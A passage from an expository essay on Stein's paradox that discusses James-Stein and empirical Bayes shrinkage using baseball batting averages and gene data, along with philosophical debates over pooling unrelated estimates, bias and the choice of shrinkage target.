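*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) reports a larger test. Brown took the 567 major-league players who had at least 11 at-bats in the first three months of the 2005 season and used their early records to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. He checked the predictions for the 499 who also had at least 11 at-bats in that later period. He subtracted the error expected from chance in the second half from each method's total, then scaled the results so that the raw averages had an error of 1. He repeated the test separately for pitchers, who are mostly weak hitters, and for everyone else.

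| Method | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean for everyone | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| James–Stein, toward the mean | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Empirical Bayes, no assumed shape for the prior | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

Even predicting the group mean for every player beat using the players' raw averages. In the full sample, shrinkage did much better than the group mean, because a single mean is a poor prediction when pitchers average .153 and other players average .255. Once Brown separated the two groups, the James–Stein rule was only slightly better than the group mean for non-pitchers and slightly worse for pitchers. Simulations suggested that the order of the better methods could easily change in another season, but that the raw averages would still come last.

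The advantage was also smaller with more data. The James–Stein error was 0.218 of the raw averages' error with one month of records for all batters, and 0.808 with five months of records for non-pitchers. The samples differ, but the formula for the savings predicts a change in this direction.

Learning a prior from the data can go wrong. Brown also tried a close variant of Efron and Morris's method for unequal variances, and its error on the full sample was 0.902, worse than the group mean. Players with more at-bats tend to hit better, and their averages lie close together. Because the method gave these players extra weight, it underestimated the spread of abilities and shrank almost every estimate to a single value. The James–Stein rule, which used one shrinkage factor for all players, avoided this problem.

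The last method in the table uses a formula that holds for any prior, not only a normal one: the Bayes estimate equals the observation plus the slope of the observations' log density at that point. (For a normal prior, the slope is −X/(1 + τ²), which gives the earlier rule.) With enough observations, a statistician can estimate this density directly. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, did so using data on the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy controls. Most genes showed little or no difference between the groups, and a few seemed to show a large one. The James–Stein rule shrinks every value to 22% of its size, so an observation of 4 becomes about 0.9. The more flexible method gives 2.56 because it shrinks small values almost to zero but leaves more of the large ones.

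### What the prior leaves out

The empirical Bayes derivation does not prove the theorem, because a rule such as halving X can have low average risk under a prior without dominating X. The theorem says that the James–Stein estimator always has lower risk than X, even when the true values don't resemble draws from a bell curve. Efron writes that the empirical Bayes reading loses this "always" but gains flexibility and scope.

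The derivation doesn't even determine which constant to use. Each squared observation has mean 1 + τ², so their average, ||X||²/p, is an equally natural estimate of 1 + τ², and it gives the rough factor 1 − p/||X||² from before the exact formula. By the risk formula in the dominance proof, that rule has higher risk than X at every θ when there are three means, equal risk when there are four, and lower risk when there are five or more.

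### Two regression lines

Another explanation, which Vassend and colleagues take from the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, uses no prior. Each quantity is a point on a graph, with the observation on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical axis. The usual estimator is the 45-degree line, θ = X. This approximates the best line for predicting observations from true values, since each observation is the true value plus an error that averages zero. But the statistician has to predict true values from observations. The least-squares line for that task is typically flatter, because the errors spread the points horizontally but not vertically.

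The flatter line can't be fitted directly while the true values are unknown, so shrinkage rules estimate it from the observations alone. In the transformed baseball data, the line fitted with hindsight has a slope of about 0.19, and Efron and Morris's rule used 0.209. The fitted line's total squared error is 4.99, so no straight line could have done much better than their rule's 5.01. Shrinkage gains less as the true values move farther apart, because the two regression lines converge.

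Comparing the two lines gives the wrong threshold for how many means shrinkage needs. Vassend and colleagues suggest that shrinkage fails for two means because, with only two points, both lines pass through both points and coincide. But a line with a free slope and height corresponds to shrinking toward the grand mean, and the two versions of that line generally differ once there are three points, while Lindley's rule needs at least four means. If the lines must pass through zero, as in the James–Stein rule, they already differ with two points, but the rule needs at least three means. The comparison leaves out the error in estimating the slope from noisy data, and Vassend and colleagues themselves call it no substitute for the detailed mathematics.

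## Should estimates of unrelated quantities be pooled?

Efron and Morris's article in Scientific American adds a nineteenth quantity, the share of foreign cars in Chicago, to the 18 batting averages. The theorem applies to the 19 proportions just as it applied to the 18, even though cars have nothing to do with baseball. Shrinking them all toward their grand mean gives a lower expected total squared error than reporting each sample proportion unchanged. The estimate for the cars then depends on the batters' records, and vice versa.

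Nobody disputes the mathematics. To conclude that a statistician ought to pool the 19 estimates, one also has to accept four premises:

1. What matters is the total squared error, in common units.
2. An estimator that dominates another is better.
3. Risk, the average over repeated samples for a fixed θ, is the right basis for comparison.
4. An arbitrary target is acceptable.

### Who pays for the lower total

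Dividing each observation by its standard error puts the car share and the batting averages in common units. An error of one standard error in the car share counts as much as an error of one standard error in Clemente's average, though nothing about cars or baseball makes the two equally bad. Vassend and colleagues note that Brown showed in 1975 that Stein's result holds for a wide range of other weights. This makes the choice of weights less important, but it doesn't justify adding the errors together in the first place. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) treats the theorem as a warning about such sums, because putting independent errors into a single number can reward combining unrelated statistics.

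Shrinkage can also lower the total error while greatly increasing the error for one quantity. Suppose that of 100 means, 99 are 0 and one is 10. The James–Stein factor is then about 1/2, so the estimate of the outlier averages about 5, and its expected squared error is about 25 instead of 1. Each of the others has an expected squared error of about 1/4 instead of 1. The total falls from 100 to about 51, and about half of the remaining error comes from the outlier. This is close to the worst case for a single mean, which Efron and Morris put at about p/4 times the risk of the usual estimator.

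In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls this the Clemente problem. Baseball fans already knew that Clemente was an unusually good hitter, and shrinkage made his estimate depend too much on less talented players.

Efron and Morris's remedy, the limited-translation rule, shrinks each estimate as before but moves it no more than a set distance from the observation. For the batters, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations changes seven of the 18 estimates. It cuts the maximum risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total risk. The uncapped rule had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations, to .290. With the cap, his estimate is .351, and he went on to hit .346.

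The cap made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. His error was 2.17 standard deviations with the raw average, 1.08 with full shrinkage and 1.49 with the cap. The cap also raised the group's total squared error from 5.01 to about 5.8, although a looser cap that keeps 90% of the saving lowered it to about 4.5. Both players' first 45 at-bats were extreme, and nobody could tell from those at-bats alone that Clemente's record was closer to his real ability than Munson's was. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew his record from other years.

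Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, get a similar effect by changing the prior. A normal prior makes unusual players extremely improbable, and Bayes' rule moves every player's estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean. A double exponential prior gives extreme values more probability, so the shift levels off, much as it does under a cap. A Cauchy prior has even heavier tails, and the shift falls back toward zero as a player gets farther from the mean. On the batting data, Cauchy priors reduced the prediction error by up to 7%.

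Pericchi and Pérez also show that changing the prior in this way is equivalent to keeping the normal prior and giving more weight to errors about exceptional players. So a statistician who thinks exceptional players are fairly common can end up with the same estimates as one who thinks they are rare but cares more about misjudging them.

Whether to accept a less accurate estimate for Clemente in exchange for a lower total error depends on what the estimates are for. Vassend and colleagues imagine two people with the same three estimation problems and the same evidence. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants a low total error, so she shrinks. Mr. One-at-a-Timer wants a low error on each problem separately, so he reports the sample means. On the authors' view, which they call holistic pragmatism, the evidence doesn't settle which error to minimise. That is a practical decision, so what counts as a good estimate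 depends partly on the estimator's goals.

This seems right about the theorem, and it limits when the theorem gives a reason to pool. A city official who only wants to know Chicago's car share gains nothing from a lower total error that includes baseball players. Reducing the total error and reducing the error of each estimate stop conflicting when the true values are close together. If the true values are all equal, Lindley's rule lowers the risk of each estimate from 1 to 3/p, so even someone who cares about only one estimate should want to shrink.

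### Bias and the search for the true value

Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, objects to ranking estimators by dominance at all. Spanos argues that estimation should pinpoint the true θ, and that accepting bias to reduce total error defeats this purpose. On this view, an estimator should at least be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true θ as data accumulate. Admissibility doesn't ensure this, since always guessing 0, whatever the data, is admissible.

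The James–Stein estimator is consistent, however, just as the usual estimator is. Suppose there are n measurements of each quantity, and let S be the sum of the squares of the p averages. Each average has variance 1/n, so the James–Stein factor is 1 − (p − 2)/(nS). As n grows, the correction fades and the estimates converge to the true values. With true values of 1, 2 and 3 and 100 measurements of each, shrinkage lowers the averages by only about 0.07%.

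Spanos also objects that dominance compares rules at every possible θ, when only the true θ matters. But a rule with lower risk at every θ has lower risk at the true one.

Shrinkage estimates are still biased when the data are finite. Vassend and colleagues reply that real problems always involve finite data, so no estimator is likely to hit the true value exactly. They think someone who cares about error in the data at hand can reasonably prefer a smaller expected error, even if the estimates are biased, but they don't claim that everyone must agree.

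Spanos has a better objection, about where the loss function comes from. A factory that ships bolts can work out what a bad batch costs. A scientist who publishes a measurement usually doesn't know who will use it or for what, and so has little basis for adding its error to the errors in other measurements. But this is an objection to using the total error, so someone who already has a reason to care about that total can still prefer the dominating rule.

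### Averaging over samples or over beliefs

Risk is an average over possible samples with θ held fixed, whereas a Bayesian averages over possible values of θ given the observed sample. The expected total squared error is then a sum with one term for each quantity. Each term is smallest when the estimate equals that quantity's posterior mean, which is its average value under the statistician's beliefs after seeing the data.

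Suppose the statistician's prior beliefs about the cars are independent of those about the batters, and the measurement errors are independent too. The batting records then have no effect on the posterior mean for the cars, so the statistician has no reason to pool the estimates, even if only the total error matters.

Vassend and colleagues accept this and conclude that holistic pragmatism conflicts with treating priors as honest beliefs. A prior that pulls all the quantities toward a common point represents a belief that they are fairly close together, which the statistician may not hold. Holistic pragmatism also conflicts with the principle that estimates should change only in response to new evidence. Someone who wants low error on each quantity on Monday and low total error on Tuesday would have to revise the estimates without any new evidence.

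A Bayesian can refuse to pool and still use an admissible rule. The Bayesian gets the inadmissible rule X only from a flat prior, whose total weight is infinite. Independent priors with finite total weight lead to other rules, which are admissible under conditions that Spanos lists. For example, if three quantities have independent normal priors with variance 9, each centred on a separate best guess, then each estimate lies 90% of the way from the guess to the observation, and no observation affects another quantity's estimate.

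The risk of this separate rule is 2.43 + D/100, where D is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and the guesses. If the prior is right, D averages 27 and the risk averages 2.70. James–Stein shrinkage toward the same guesses has an average risk of 2.90, and the usual estimator, X, has risk 3. If the guesses are poor enough that D exceeds 57, the separate rule does worse than X. Its risk grows without limit as D increases, while the James–Stein risk stays below 3.

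Pooling therefore makes it possible to dominate X, which no rule can do without pooling. Suppose a rule estimated each quantity from its own observation alone and still dominated X. Since the true values can vary separately, the worst-case risks of the p parts would add up to no more than p, the risk of X. No estimator of a single mean has a worst-case risk below 1, so each part's would be exactly 1. Each part would then never do worse than the usual estimator of its mean. Because the usual estimator is admissible for one mean, no part could do better anywhere either, so the rule could not dominate X.

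Averaging the error over X with θ fixed and averaging it over θ with X fixed can favour different estimators on the same data. With X = (1, 2, 3), Stein's unbiased estimate of the James–Stein risk is 3 − 1/14, or about 2.93, compared with 3 for X itself. Under a flat prior, the expected total squared error of the same James–Stein estimates is 3 + 1/14, or about 3.07, because moving the estimates away from X adds the square of the distance moved. The flat prior therefore favours the unshrunk estimates for every possible X, even though shrinkage has lower risk for every possible θ. Such a complete conflict can't arise under a prior with finite total weight, because the risk averaged over θ then equals the posterior error averaged over X.

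Vassend and colleagues treat X and shrinkage as equally good under a flat prior and suggest choosing between them by risk. They are equal only before the data arrive, when both have infinite expected error; afterwards, X has the lower expected error under the flat prior. This is better seen as a problem with flat priors than as a defence of X, since nobody's actual beliefs have infinite total weight. A Bayesian with real beliefs already has a better rule than X and needs the James–Stein guarantee only in case those beliefs are badly wrong.

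### The choice of target

Vassend and colleagues suppose that 40% of the cars in the Chicago sample are foreign. The statistician could just as well record that 60% are domestic. The grand mean of the 19 proportions is close to 27% either way, so shrinkage lowers the estimated share of whichever type the statistician records.

To see how much this matters, suppose the sample contains 45 cars, so that its 18 foreign cars match Clemente's 18 hits in 45 at-bats. Lindley's rule on the transformed scale then gives these estimates:

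| Estimate | Batters pooled, cars left alone | Pooled, counting foreign cars | Pooled, counting domestic cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of cars | 40% | 31% | 53% |
| Clemente | .290 | .306 | .350 |
| Munson | .244 | .241 | .217 |

The two ways of coding the Chicago cars move the estimate for the cars in opposite directions and give estimates for Clemente that differ by 44 points. The same thing could happen among the batters alone if the statistician recorded hits for some players and failures for others.

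Both codings are guaranteed a lower risk than the 19 sample proportions, but the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A target of 50% would remove the conflict, because it is the same whether foreign or domestic cars are counted. But 50% is far from most of the batting averages, so the James–Stein rule would move the transformed proportions only about 8% of the way toward it.

*Reversing the Stein Effect* goes further and argues that an arbitrary target can make the estimates worse than X. In its example, a *Star Trek* story, the starship Enterprise has drifted at random to a known point X, and the crew want to send a probe toward a space station at an unknown point θ. One officer proposes aiming at the James–Stein estimate, arguing that shrinkage toward any target will help. The crew members each suggest their own home planet as the target, and the planets happen to lie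 symmetrically around the ship. If the crew choose one of these targets at random, the probe's expected error is larger than if it stayed with the ship.

For example, suppose the chosen planet is always two standard deviations from X, in a random direction. In three dimensions, the James–Stein rule moves the estimate half a standard deviation toward the planet. Because the direction is independent of the error in X, the move adds its squared length, 0.25, to the risk, which rises from 3 to 3.25.

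The theorem still holds, because it requires a target that doesn't depend on the errors in X, and these planets do depend on them, since they surround X wherever the ship ends up. Some targets computed from the data keep the guarantee, such as the grand mean in Lindley's rule when there are four or more means. Vassend and colleagues say the target has to be relatively stable from one data set to another.

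Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that a statistician without reliable prior knowledge should report X. They take up George Barnard's 1962 comparison with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equal bales of hay with no reason to choose either, and they think the ass is right to stay put. Vassend and colleagues object that Perlman and Chaudhuri don't explain why such a statistician would end up using a target that follows the data. The objection is sound, since anyone who chooses a target before looking at the data keeps the guarantee.

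The guaranteed improvement may be very small, though. For three means with ||θ||² = 100, so that θ is only ten standard errors from the target, shrinkage reduces the total expected squared error by about 0.01 out of 3. At a thousand standard errors, which is easy to reach with precise measurements and an arbitrary target, the reduction is about 0.000001.

### Which cases belong together

The theorem compares pooling only with reporting X, not with other choices of what to pool. Suppose the batters' true values are their averages for the rest of the season, and 40% of Chicago's cars are foreign. Reporting all 19 sample proportions has a risk of 19. Pooling only the batters lowers the risk to about 7.8. Adding the cars to the pool raises it to about 8.6 if the statistician counts foreign cars, or about 12.7 if the statistician counts domestic ones, both still below 19.

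Choosing which estimates to pool takes knowledge of the subject. Vassend and colleagues would pool the average heights of northern European countries, because there is reason to expect these to be similar. They would also pool estimates for major-league batters, but leave out any player already known to be outstanding.

Efron gives the example of a trial that compares a placebo with a single and a double dose of a new drug. The double dose clearly works, but the result for the single dose falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the US Food and Drug Administration would not approve it. Efron would still bet on the single dose, because the result for the double dose is indirect evidence about it. That judgement relies on knowing that both doses are of the same drug, which the p-values don't show.

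Efron has no general method for deciding which cases are relevant to one another. In a later book, which Vassend and colleagues quote, he wrote that "scientific guidance would be most welcome at this point". He offered some hints about a more principled approach, but said statisticians still mostly rely on subjective judgement.
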